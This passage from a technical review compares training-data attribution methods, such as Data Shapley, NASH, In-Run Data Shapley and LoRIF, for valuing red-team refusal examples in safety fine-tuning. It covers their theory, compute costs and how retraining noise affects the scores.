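where each example i has a fixed weight wᵢ, the sum runs over the examples in S, and f is an increasing function. The highest-scoring k examples are then the best possible set of k, for every k.

This condition allows for diminishing returns, since the function f can flatten out so that the hundredth refusal adds less than the first. But the weights fix which of two examples adds more, whatever else is in the set, and when examples overlap, that order can change. No choice of weights and f fits the burglary example. A′ alone scores higher than B alone, so A′ would need the larger weight, but once A is in the set, adding B gives a higher score than adding A′, so B would need the larger weight.

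The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Shapley selection can still work when the condition fails. Tian and colleagues quote a guarantee from earlier work that covers some of these cases. It applies when adding examples never lowers utility and brings diminishing returns. If no example loses more than a fraction c of its marginal value between being added first and being added last, the top-scoring k examples achieve at least (1 − c)² of the best possible utility, which is 64% when c = 0.2. An exact duplicate's marginal value falls to zero, so c is 1 and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

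Data Shapley is more dependable when the dataset mixes good examples with bad ones. Suppose a dataset contains n clean examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the n examples with the highest Shapley scores are then the best set of that size. They tested this with simple classifiers on public datasets, comparing the Shapley choice with 50,000 random subsets. On clean data, the Shapley choice was about as good as the average random subset and much worse than the best one. When they mislabeled many of the examples, it roughly matched or beat the best random subset.

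This makes Data Shapley better suited to finding the few responses in safety data that comply with harmful requests than to choosing among hundreds of sound refusals. In an early application to language models, *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023) calculated values for a simple linear classifier built on a language model's internal representations. They also used the low end of the ranking, dropping the lowest-valued examples and fine-tuning the language model on the rest. On the smallest of three datasets, this raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.1% for one model and from 61.8% to 65.2% for another, whereas removing the same number of examples at random lowered it to 68.4% and 58.9%. On the two larger datasets, the gains over the full data were below one percentage point.

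Wang, Yang and colleagues also offer a way to predict whether Shapley selection will work. Estimating Shapley values by retraining produces scores for many subsets. A developer can fit a function of the form above to these scores and check how well it predicts the scores of other subsets. In their experiments, selection worked better where the fit was better, though a poor fit was little help in predicting whether selection would work. The check is less reliable for comparing datasets from different domains.

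### NASH: separate scores for each test item

Tian and colleagues accept that Shapley values cannot guide selection for an arbitrary utility function, but argue that utilities in machine learning are not arbitrary. Accuracy, for example, is an average over many test items. A single score per training example does not show which items the example helps with, so two examples with equal scores may be copies or may complement each other. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each training example on each test item. This requires no extra retraining, because measuring accuracy already involves checking every item.

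The theory rests on an assumption that, for a given test item, a training example either never hurts or never helps. An example that sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one must never do the reverse. Under this assumption, the model will probably get an item right if the chosen examples' values for that item add up to more than some threshold. The thresholds are unknown, so NASH instead chooses the set M that maximises

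−Σₜ exp(−λ uₜ(M)),

where uₜ(M) is the sum of the chosen examples' Shapley values on test item t, and λ is a setting that controls how quickly returns diminish. It builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that raises this total most. Further help with an item that the set already covers counts for little.

In the burglary example, let each point of safety be one harmful test prompt that the model learns to refuse. Training on A or A′ teaches the model to refuse the same six burglary prompts, and training on B teaches it to refuse two prescription prompts. On each burglary prompt, A and A′ each have a value of ½ and B has a value of 0. On each prescription prompt, B has a value of 1. NASH chooses A first (A′ is tied with it). With λ = 2, adding A′ would then raise the total by 1.40 and adding B would raise it by 1.73, so NASH chooses B and reaches the best pair. With λ =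 1, the increases are 1.43 for A′ and 1.26 for B, so NASH chooses the duplicate. NASH reduces the preference for duplicates by an amount that depends on λ, although performance was not sensitive to λ on the datasets that Tian and colleagues used.

They tested NASH on simple models trained on tabular data and on two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size they tried, including on clean datasets where Data Shapley did no better than random selection. On the language models, it also beat influence functions and TracIn. NASH still beat Data Shapley when they added wrong labels, although Data Shapley improved as the proportion of wrong labels grew.

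These tasks have short, fixed answers, while refusing harmful requests is a less clearly defined behaviour. The approach should still work in principle, since attack success and over-refusal are both averages over test prompts. The developer would see whether a refusal in the training data has positive values on harmful test prompts and negative values on harmless ones. But the consistency assumption may fail if the same refusal makes the model more cautious when combined with some training data and better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones when combined with other data.

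### Credit within a single training run

The methods so far define v(S) by training a model on S, which is impractical for large models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by changing the utility function. Their In-Run Data Shapley treats each gradient step as a small game of its own. The players are the examples in that step's batch, and the prize is the resulting reduction in the loss on a test example. For a subset S of the batch, the utility of step t is

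Uₜ(S) = L(test, θₜ) − L(test, θₜ − η Σ ∇L(z, θₜ)),

where θₜ are the parameters before the step, η is the step size and the sum runs over the examples in S. An example's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps that used it.

Because each step is small, a simple approximation of the loss works well, and a formula gives the Shapley values without trying out subsets. If the approximation is linear, each example contributes the same amount whichever others are present. Its Shapley value for the step is then its TracIn score, the dot product of the test and training gradients times the step size. This version does not discount duplicates within a batch.

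A second-order approximation adds an interaction term:

−(η²/2) ∇L(z)ᵀ H Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ),

where H is the curvature of the test loss and the sum runs over the whole batch. If the batch contains many examples that push in the same direction as z, and the test loss curves upwards in that direction, the term lowers z's value.

Suppose a one-parameter model is 1 away from the best value for the test example, the test loss is half the squared distance, and each copy of a training example moves the model 0.1 closer. A single copy in the batch has a Shapley value of 0.095. If the batch holds ten copies, each has a value of 0.05, and their total of 0.5 equals the true reduction in loss. The first-order formula would give each copy 0.1, for a total of 1, twice the true reduction.

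The interaction term covers only copies in the same batch. For copies in different batches, the credit depends on their order, as it does with TracIn. If one step on A fully taught the burglary refusal before the model trained on A′, A would earn all 6 points, whereas ordinary Data Shapley gives each copy 3.

In-Run Data Shapley therefore identifies which examples moved this particular model at the steps when training used them. It does not estimate what a model trained without those examples would have been like. Each step's comparison starts from the actual parameters θₜ, which all the earlier data helped to produce, so summing the step utilities for a subset S does not give the performance of a model trained on S alone.

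Wang, Mittal and colleagues present the focus on one model as an advantage, because retraining-based values average over many models that nobody will deploy and vary with the randomness of training. They recommend retraining-based values for understanding how data contributes to a learning process in general, which is closer to what a developer needs when choosing red-team examples for the next training run.

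In a test that trained a small GPT-2 model on a large collection of text, about 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. Removing those texts and retraining let the model reach a given test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The first-order version did about as well, so the adjustment for overlap made little difference here. It also barely changed the results of a search for the source of paraphrased passages. When the test passage shared only a topic with its source, the source ranked 146th on average among about 320,000 texts under the first-order version and 142nd under the second-order one.

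One practical drawback is that the developer must choose the test examples before training starts. Someone who discovers a new kind of attack afterwards would need to approximate the scores from saved checkpoints.

The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, whereas most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated retraining-based Shapley values for the same data and model under each optimizer. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058. Noise in the estimates also lowers the correlation, so the optimizer may account for only part of the disagreement.

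Their version replaces the raw training gradient in the dot product with the update that Adam makes. To keep the contributions additive, it treats Adam's running averages as fixed when estimating the effect of leaving an example out of a step. This ignores the example's effect on later steps through those averages. The scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effect of leaving examples out of a single Adam step. The plain-gradient scores reached 0.84 in the same test and fell as low as 0.11 elsewhere. The 0.999 correlation does not measure how well the scores predict the result of retraining without an example.

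Ding and colleagues did retrain after removing groups of examples. They fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative, and tested it on 872 others. Accuracy was 88.8% after removing the lowest-scoring tenth, 87.0% after removing a random tenth, and 85.6% after removing the highest-scoring tenth. When they removed a fifth, the model trained without the lowest-scoring examples classified only about three more test sentences correctly than the one trained after random removal.

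### Valuing whole preference datasets

Valuing a few large sources instead of thousands of single examples also reduces retraining. Nine sources have 511 non-empty combinations, and ordinary Data Shapley needs a model trained on each. The method that Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues applied to nine sources of preference data needs only nine models, one per source. For n sources, it needs n training runs instead of 2ⁿ − 1.

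The saving comes from the form of certain training objectives, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and a variant called IPO. These reward the model for raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. Tamine and colleagues consider training on one source at a time, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. The objective depends only on the change from the reference. So if each stage reaches its exact optimum, and the source's preferences determine that optimum uniquely, a source always shifts the relative log-probability of two responses by the same amount, and the order of the sources makes no difference.

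The effects of the sources therefore add up. Let π₀ be the starting model and πᵢ the model trained on source i alone. For a combination S of sources, the score of response y to prompt x is

log π₀(y | x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)],

with the sum running over the sources in S. This equals the log-probability under the sequentially trained model, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The developer can use these scores to work out which of several candidate responses each of the 511 models would prefer. The method cannot generate new text from those models, so it could test whether a model prefers a given refusal to a given harmful answer, but not measure attack success on freely written responses.

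Real training does not reach an exact optimum. To see how much this matters, Tamine and colleagues trained four small models sequentially on combinations of three, six and nine sources, in three orders each. They measured how strongly the models favoured preferred responses over rejected ones and compared the results with the formula's predictions. Neither the prediction error nor the effect of changing the order was ever more than twice the retraining noise, which is the average difference between runs with the same data and order but different random seeds.

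This is good evidence for the approximation, but an error about as large as retraining noise can still exceed the value of a source that contributes little. The test also compares the formula with sequential training, but developers often train on their sources together, which can produce a different model.

The nine sources came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For a Qwen2.5 model, the two outliers mentioned earlier were the chat collections ShareGPT and UltraChat under the reward model UltraRM, so the choice of reward model would matter most to their contributors. Most of the FLAN-derived sources, which come from a collection of standard language tasks, had values close to zero under all three reward models.

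Because the formula is additive, it counts a source's effect on the log-probabilities twice if a developer adds an exact copy of that source. This is correct for exact sequential training, because the second stage applies the same shift again to a reference that has already shifted. But in pooled training, duplicating the entire dataset leaves the average loss, and therefore the optimum, unchanged.

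Whether the second copy changes the model's behaviour depends on how close the model already was to refusing. Suppose that each copy of a source raises the log-odds of refusing a burglary request by 2, and that the model refuses when the log-odds are above zero. If the log-odds start at −1, one copy is enough to produce a refusal. If they start at −3, it takes both. Data Shapley gives each copy half the credit in either case, although only in the first could a developer drop one copy without losing the refusal.

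## The cost of computing the scores

Measuring an example's marginal safety value directly from the definition means retraining the model without that example and testing the model again. Doing this for every example takes far too many training runs for most safety datasets, so nearly all practical methods estimate the result from gradients or activations.

### Counting training runs

For a dataset of 10,000 red-team examples, exact leave-one-out values require 10,000 training runs, plus one on the full set. Exact Data Shapley values require training a model on every non-empty subset, which means 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1 models, a number with 3,011 digits.

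In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 11,604 safety examples in 3.01 hours on one A100, an Nvidia processor (GPU) for training AI models. At that rate, a run on 10,000 examples takes about 2.6 hours. Leave-one-out values require a run for each example, so computing all 10,000 takes 26,000 GPU-hours, or three years on one GPU. A hundred GPUs would finish in eleven days, which a large developer could afford. But with only one run per example, the noise from retraining could easily be larger than the differences being measured.

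*Data Shapley* reduces the number of training runs by estimating the Shapley values from a sample of random orders of the examples. Each order takes n runs, because the developer retrains after adding each example, and gives one marginal contribution per example. Averaging over m orders therefore takes m × n runs instead of 2ⁿ − 1.

*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a number of orders that is enough to estimate one example's value to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

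m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / 2ε²,

where r is the range of the example's marginal contributions. Suppose the safety score runs from 0 to 1 and no example ever moves it by more than 0.05 in either direction, so r is 0.1. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, 185 orders are enough, or 1.85 million training runs.

That error is still far too large. If the whole dataset raises the safety score by 0.8, the average example is worth 0.00008, and an error of 0.01 is 125 times that. Reducing the error to the size of the average value would take about 2.9 million orders, or 29 billion runs. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but ten times the precision generally requires a hundred times as many orders.

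*Data Shapley* also proposes truncation, which stops an order once the score is close to that of the full dataset and counts the remaining contributions as zero. If safety levels off after 1,000 examples, truncation skips the largest nine tenths of the runs, which take up about 99% of the training time. It saves about 92% of the time if every run also includes 20,000 ordinary instructions, as in the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues. Truncation does not reduce the number of orders, so retraining-based Shapley values remain practical only for small models or for a handful of large data sources.

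### The backward pass and the ghost dot product

Gradient methods replace retraining with one gradient per training example. Each gradient requires a forward pass, which runs the text through the model, and a backward pass, which computes how each parameter affects the loss and takes about twice as much computation. Ordinary training processes many examples together and keeps only the sum of their gradients. Attribution needs each gradient separately. The obvious way to get them is to process one example at a time, but this leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused.

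The "ghost dot product" of Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoids this when the score is a dot product between a training gradient and a test gradient. Like EK-FAC, it uses the fact that an example's gradient in a linear layer is the product of the layer's input a and error signal δ. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

(a₁ · a₂)(δ₁ · δ₂).

For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, each gradient has 16 million entries, but the formula uses only vectors with 4,000 entries, which an ordinary backward pass already produces. For texts, the formula becomes a sum over pairs of tokens. If the test example is in the same batch as the training examples, a single pass gives all their scores without forming any individual gradient.

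Computing first-order In-Run Data Shapley values barely slowed training when Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on one A100. The second-order version took about twice as long as plain training, and both versions were more than 30 times as fast as the direct calculation. Ding and colleagues adapted the method to the Adam optimizer and processed 87.9 examples per second, compared with 92.4 for plain training and 25.6 for the direct calculation. Their version needed almost no extra memory, while the direct calculation raised peak memory use from 5.2 to 13.0 gigabytes.

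### Storing and compressing gradients

Ghost dot products work only for test prompts chosen before training. Scoring the data against new prompts later requires storing the training gradients or computing them again. Storing them is impractical without compression, because a full gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and 10,000 of them take 140 terabytes.

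EK-FAC software usually recomputes the training gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) ran EK-FAC on GPT-2 small with about 233,000 training texts. Preparing the curvature statistics took 7 hours, and scoring the training data against a batch of 487 test texts took another 20. Scoring also took most of the time in the timing tests of *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). The EK-FAC jobs used 820 of that study's 2,426 GPU-hours, although they covered only three methods.

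The alternative is to store compressed gradients. Random projection multiplies a layer's inputs and error signals by fixed random matrices that reduce them to d₁ and d₂ numbers. The gradient becomes a d₁ × d₂ table, and dot products between these tables match those between the full gradients on average. With d₁ = d₂ = 32, each example needs 1,024 numbers per layer. LoRIF then approximates the table as the outer product of two 32-entry vectors, which takes 64 numbers. Using c pairs of vectors takes c(d₁ + d₂) numbers and gives a closer fit.

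One pair is a crude approximation, capturing only 30% to 39% of the table's total squared size for GPT-2 small and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3. But Li and colleagues found that a larger projection improved the scores more than extra pairs did, and compression frees the space for a larger projection. They measured the scores' quality by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the correlation between predicted outputs and those of models retrained on random subsets of the data. On GPT-2 small, LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.207 with 17 gibibytes of storage, while projection alone reached 0.214 with 144 gibibytes. EK-FAC, which skips these compressions, reached 0.394.

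The curvature matrix is a separate problem, because it has D² entries for a projected gradient of D numbers. At one of the larger settings that Li and colleagues used, D is about 147,000 for some layers of GPT-2 small, and a single such matrix would fill 87 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients vary most. The score is then approximately

(1/λ) [g_test · g_train − Σᵢ σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) · g′_test,ᵢ g′_train,ᵢ],

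where λ is the damping, σᵢ² is the curvature along direction i, and g′ᵢ is a gradient's component in that direction. The calculation starts from a plain dot product and subtracts most of the contribution from sharply curved directions. It would subtract almost nothing for flat ones, so leaving them out changes little. With r = 4,096, the layer needs 2.4 gigabytes.

These savings apply to storage and later queries, but the developer still has to compute every gradient once. For OLMo-3 and 2.2 million training examples, computing them took about 68 hours on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Scoring all the examples against 1,000 test responses then took 36 seconds with LoRIF, compared with 13 minutes with projection alone. At the same rate, computing the gradients for 10,000 red-team examples would take 19 minutes, and the projected gradients would fit in about 7 gibibytes without LoRIF. Compression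 is therefore more useful for screening an entire instruction dataset than for valuing a red-team set.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the computation needed to obtain the gradients. Their SimpleLoRIF runs the backward pass through only the last four blocks of the model, for which they report a 92% speedup. It also drops the curvature correction, leaving only gradient similarity, which they consider sufficient for ranking examples. They computed the gradients on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used the scores to filter data for larger ones, which works only if scores transfer between models.

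### Measured running times

The table below adds timings from Rosser and Lee's Alignment Forum post about an attempt to filter fine-tuning data, and from Kowal and colleagues, whose Vector Filter scores examples by their activations along a chosen direction.

| Method | Examples | Model used for scoring | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (Rosser and Lee) | 25,000 | OLMo-3 7B with a small trainable adapter | 8 H200s | About 2 hours |
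| LoRIF (Li and colleagues) | 2.2 million | OLMo-3 7B | 1 H200 | 68–72 hours to prepare |
| LoRIF (Li and colleagues) | 3.8 million | Apertus-70B | 2 H200s | 186–200 hours to prepare |
| SimpleLoRIF (Reddy and colleagues) | 939,343 | Qwen 3 0.6B | 8 H100s | 1 hour 1 minute |
| Influence function (Kowal and colleagues) | 1,000 | 7B to 8B | Not stated with the timings | 1,161 seconds |
| Vector Filter (Kowal and colleagues) | 1,000 | 7B to 8B | Not stated with the timings | 57 seconds |
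| Pharmacist (Liu and colleagues) | 11,604 | Llama2-7B | 1 A100 | 3.87 hours |

Only the two rows from Kowal and colleagues are directly comparable. SimpleLoRIF processed about 74 times as many examples per GPU-hour as EK-FAC did for Rosser and Lee, but it used a model less than a tenth of the size and no curvature information. Even on the same type of chip and with a model of the same size, LoRIF's preparation was about 20 times as fast per example as that EK-FAC run. This may be partly because Li and colleagues cut examples off at 1,024 tokens, while Rosser and Lee kept examples of up to 8,192 tokens.

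Studies also differ in which steps they time. The throughput figures in *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, exclude training the model, loading the data and retraining models for comparison.

### When scoring costs more than it saves

Pharmacist shows that selecting examples can take longer than training. It learns a weight for each safety example by taking a trial training step on a weighted batch, simulating a step of harmful fine-tuning, and adjusting the weights to keep the loss on held-out data low. Choosing 5,000 of the 11,604 examples took 3.87 hours and training on them took 1.29 hours, for a total of 5.16 hours, compared with 3.01 hours to train on all the examples.

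Liu and colleagues point out that selection only has to be done once. Each later run on the smaller set saves 1.72 hours, so three runs save more than the 3.87 hours spent on selection. With RepNoise, a slower training method meant to make safety training harder to undo, a single run is enough, because training time falls from 9.96 to 4.30 hours. But training on 5,000 random examples saves the same amount of time and requires no time for selection, so Pharmacist's selection is worthwhile only if it produces a safer model. In this test, after further fine-tuning on data that was one tenth harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 61.3% of harmful prompts with Pharmacist's selection and 65.1% with the random one.

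A fair comparison puts both costs in one budget. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes this as choosing a subset S of the data D so that

C_T(S) + Σ C_v(x) ≤ C,

where C_T(S) is the cost of training on S, C_v(x) is the cost of scoring example x, and the sum runs over all of D. The developer pays to score even the examples that end up discarded. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, varied model size, training length and selection method under such a budget, and found that many of the more powerful methods were almost never the best use of compute. Gradient-based selection required the trained model to be about ten times the size of the model that scored the data. For perplexity, a cheaper score based on how well a model predicts the text, the ratio was five.

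Reusing computation across targets can reduce the compute needed for each one. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), seven target tasks shared a preliminary training run and the gradients for about 270,000 instruction examples. Selecting data for each task then took 0.07 GPU-hours, or about four minutes. A developer who has scored examples for their effect on attack success can likewise score them for their effect on over-refusal with little extra compute.

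Selecting among 10,000 red-team examples could save at most a training run of a few hours. Finding harmful examples is a better reason to score a dataset of that size than saving compute, which is a weak reason unless the developer trains on the dataset repeatedly.

### The cost of checking a score

Retraining is still the direct way to check whether a score is right, but it now takes much more compute than the scoring. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used EK-FAC to trace how language models learn grammar. Fitting the curvature and scoring the data took 190 GPU-hours. Training the study's 275 models, 270 of them to check the results, took about 5,700 GPU-hours on faster chips. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) timed its attribution method on models of up to seven billion parameters but limited its main retraining tests to models of 160 million or fewer, mainly because of the compute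 required.

Checking single examples takes the most compute, because their effects are small compared with retraining noise. To test 50 removals from a set of 1,024 texts, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times. They trained it on the full set and on the set without each of the 50 texts, each with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. The same test on Llama2-7B with 10,000 red-team examples would take about 6,600 A100-hours and cover only 0.5% of the dataset. Scoring the whole dataset on one H200 would take 19 minutes at Li and colleagues' rate, or about 6 hours at Rosser and Lee's.

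Li and colleagues considered even the LDS, which took 500 training runs on GPT-2 small, infeasible for their larger models. For those models they used a "tail-patch" test, which gives the finished model one more training step on the highest-scoring examples and measures whether the target response becomes more likely. On GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed closely for gradient-based methods. But the tail-patch test shows only that the examples can make a response more likely, not that the response depends on them.

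For red-team datasets of this size, the main limit is checking the scores. Checking groups takes much less compute than checking single examples. Three training runs without the highest-scoring tenth of the data and three without a random tenth would take about 14 A100-hours at the Llama2-7B rate. Comparing them can show whether the highest-scoring tenth matters more than a random tenth, but not which of its 1,000 examples are responsible.

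## How stable the scores are when training is repeated or scaled up

Models trained on the same data differ because training randomizes the order of the examples and sometimes the starting parameters, and this difference is called retraining noise. If a developer fine-tunes a model once with a red-team example and once without it, the difference between the two models reflects both the example's effect and retraining noise, and two runs are not enough to separate them. Attribution scores have the same problem because every method calculates them from one or more trained models.

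How much the noise matters depends on the question. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models while they train, points out that researchers often confuse explaining how each example affected one finished model with predicting what would happen after reshuffling the data and retraining. A developer choosing red-team examples for the next run needs the prediction, so has to allow for noise.

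### Checking scores against retrained models

The most direct check is how well the scores predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Influence functions have a poor reputation on this test, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues trace to Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). That paper reported that the functions could not predict the results accurately. Bae and colleagues also found weak or negative correlations when they retrained from the original starting point.

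The standard alternative is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Li and colleagues used to test LoRIF. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, typically half of it each.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on a test query.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
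4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and outputs across the subsets, and average it over the test queries.

Two random halves of a dataset differ by thousands of examples, so the outputs of models trained on them vary much more than they do when a single example is removed, and noise hides less of the variation.

### How noise lowers the LDS

Noise still lowers the LDS, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how much. Let λ be the variance of the output between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. With R runs per subset,

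measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

The noise left after averaging R runs increases the spread of the outputs without making them easier to predict. The formula holds for Pearson correlation, and rank correlation behaves almost identically in their data.

Vary and colleagues used 28,000 trained models to estimate λ on three tasks: CIFAR-10 (sorting small pictures into ten classes), QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question), and WikiText-2 (predicting Wikipedia text). The table gives the median λ over the test queries and the share of the true correlation that would remain according to the formula.

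| Task and model | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, perfect scores would reach a correlation of only 0.48 if researchers trained one model per subset.

The correction requires at least two runs per subset because it estimates the noise variance from the spread between runs on the same subset. Dividing this estimate by R, the number of runs per subset, gives the noise variance in the subset averages. Subtracting that from the total variance of the averages leaves the variance due to the data, which is used to compute the corrected correlation. If noise accounts for half of the variance in the averages, the corrected correlation is about 1.4 times the measured one.

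The correction also saves compute. Halving the estimate's error takes four times as many training runs with the correction and about eight times as many without it, even with the best split between subsets and seeds. On CIFAR-10, two runs per subset with the correction left less bias than 20 per subset without it. With a separate adjustment for the downward bias that comes from using few subsets, estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as those from 96.

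On WikiText-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464, estimated with five runs per subset. Removing the noise in this estimate would raise the LDS to only about 0.48, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the scores themselves.

None of the three tasks is a safety task, but the two with low noise start from a pretrained model, as safety fine-tuning does. The CIFAR-10 models start from random parameters, which may explain part of the difference in λ, although the tasks differ in other ways too. All three tasks use smooth outputs, such as the loss on a text, whereas attack success depends on sampled answers and a judge's verdicts, which add noise. A developer would therefore have to measure λ separately for a set of refusals.

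### Why a good LDS can hide a bad ranking

The LDS tests sums of scores, and a few strong examples can dominate a sum. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples whose effects simply add up. Fifty raise the output by 1 each. Of the other 950, half raise it by 0.05 each and half lower it by 0.05 each. A method scores the first 50 perfectly but reverses the sign of the other 950. Across random halves of the data, its predictions still have a correlation of 0.90 with the true outputs. A developer who used these scores to delete harmful examples would delete 475 helpful ones and keep all 475 harmful ones.

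The LDS also measures an example's effect when half of the other data is missing, which changes the value of duplicates. In the earlier example, including either or both of the near-identical burglary prompts A and A′ adds 6 points to the safety score. In a large dataset, a random half that contains A lacks A′ about half the time, so A is worth about 3 points on average. A method that gives A a score of 3 will do well on the LDS, even though removing A from the full dataset would change nothing.

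Random halves also don't show what happens when a developer deletes a whole cluster of similar refusals. If the dataset has ten near-copies of a prompt, only about one random half in 1,000 leaves out all ten.

### Leave-one-out effects averaged over many runs

Single examples therefore need a separate test. Leave-one-out retraining can serve if its poor results come mostly from noise, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue. They trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete, retrained it with single examples removed, and compared the retrained models' outputs with predictions from a method that follows the training path. The correlation was close to zero with single runs and rose as they averaged the outputs over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with hundreds of seeds per removed example.

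The experiment shows that scores can carry information about single examples even when a test based on single runs detects none. But it was a favourable case, because the network was tiny and the method differentiates through every training step, which takes a lot of compute for language models. In a larger model, a near-zero correlation could mean that the test was too noisy or that the scores are bad, and single runs are not enough to tell which.

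Vary and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how many runs a language model would need. If the effects of n training examples are additive, removing random halves produces n/4 times as much variance in the output as removing single examples, while the noise stays about the same. WikiText-2 has 4,656 training texts, so a λ of 0.39 for random halves corresponds to about 450 for single removals. With one run per removal, perfect scores would have a correlation of about 0.05. Raising that to 0.9 would take roughly 1,900 runs for each removed text.

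Averaging over runs also hides some effects, because removing an example can make the output vary more between training runs without changing its average. For each of two datasets, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets by their effect on the mean output and again by their effect on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets on one dataset and 11% on the other.

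Suppose that removing one refusal example from the training data leaves the average attack success rate across runs at 10% but widens the usual range from 9–11% to 5–15%. If the developer defines v(S) as an average over runs, the example's value would be zero. But a developer who trains one model and releases it would have good reason to keep the example, since without it that model's rate could be as high as 15%. The ordinary LDS also uses only averages, so finding the example would not improve a method's score.

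### Scores that change with the seed

Noise also affects the scores directly. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small handwritten-digit classifier under two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images. One image had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Across repeated runs with shuffled data, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (which uses compressed gradients) each selected inconsistent sets of examples.

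Panda and colleagues respond by building retraining noise into the definition of influence. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to train on the full dataset D or on D without a subset S, and then shows an observer only the result, such as the loss on a test prompt. S is influential to the extent that the observer can tell which dataset produced it. The observer can make two kinds of error: concluding that S is missing when it is not, with probability α, or overlooking that it is missing, with probability β. Panda and colleagues show that for training with many small steps, the trade-off between these errors approaches that of two bell curves with the same spread. A single number then describes it:

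μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The value of μ is the distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the observer accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, they will notice the removal 26% of the time when μ = 1 and 91% of the time when μ = 3.

Under the definition, a developer can reasonably ignore an example if removing it would make no detectable difference, but this reasoning does not extend to groups of such examples. A thousand refusals could each have a μ of 0.05, which is practically undetectable, and together still account for most of the model's safety.

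Estimating μ as defined would take hundreds of training runs with and without S. The f-INE algorithm replaces them with one run and an auxiliary model that helps cancel shared trends. At successive checkpoints, it takes the products of the test example's gradient with the gradients of training batches, some with S and some without. It uses these two sets of products in place of the two sets of training outcomes. However, checkpoints from one run share the same history, so they are a weak substitute for runs with other seeds.

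To test f-INE's stability, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B three times on a set of instructions, some of them biased. They divided the standard deviation of each example's scores across the three runs by the absolute value of their mean. On average, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models.

Stability is necessary for choosing data, but it doesn't make a score accurate. Ranking examples by length, for example, would give the same result in every run. The ratio may also favour f-INE. It becomes very large for scores that average close to zero, and f-INE tends to push scores away from zero because it reports the largest value of μ over many thresholds.

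Noise can be worse in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from responses it generates during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three such runs that differed only in their random seeds. Measured with 20 probes, the strength of the behaviour that emerged was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

That study compared a score based on the direction of the gradients with one based only on their length. After the researchers adjusted for the fluency of the responses, the length score beat chance in the first run, the direction score did in the second, and both did in the third. No run met the planned criterion for success, which required the direction score to clearly beat both chance and the length score. In the second run, the direction score reached 0.624 on a measure of how accurately it separated the responses, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers generated new responses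 from the same saved model, without any retraining, the figure fell to 0.526, which they could not distinguish from chance.

### How many test prompts one example needs

A safety test adds sampling error to all of this. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful prompts harmfully, and a developer wants to know whether one red-team example changes that rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the models with and without the example each answer n independent prompts, the standard error of the difference is

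√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n) = √(0.18 / n).

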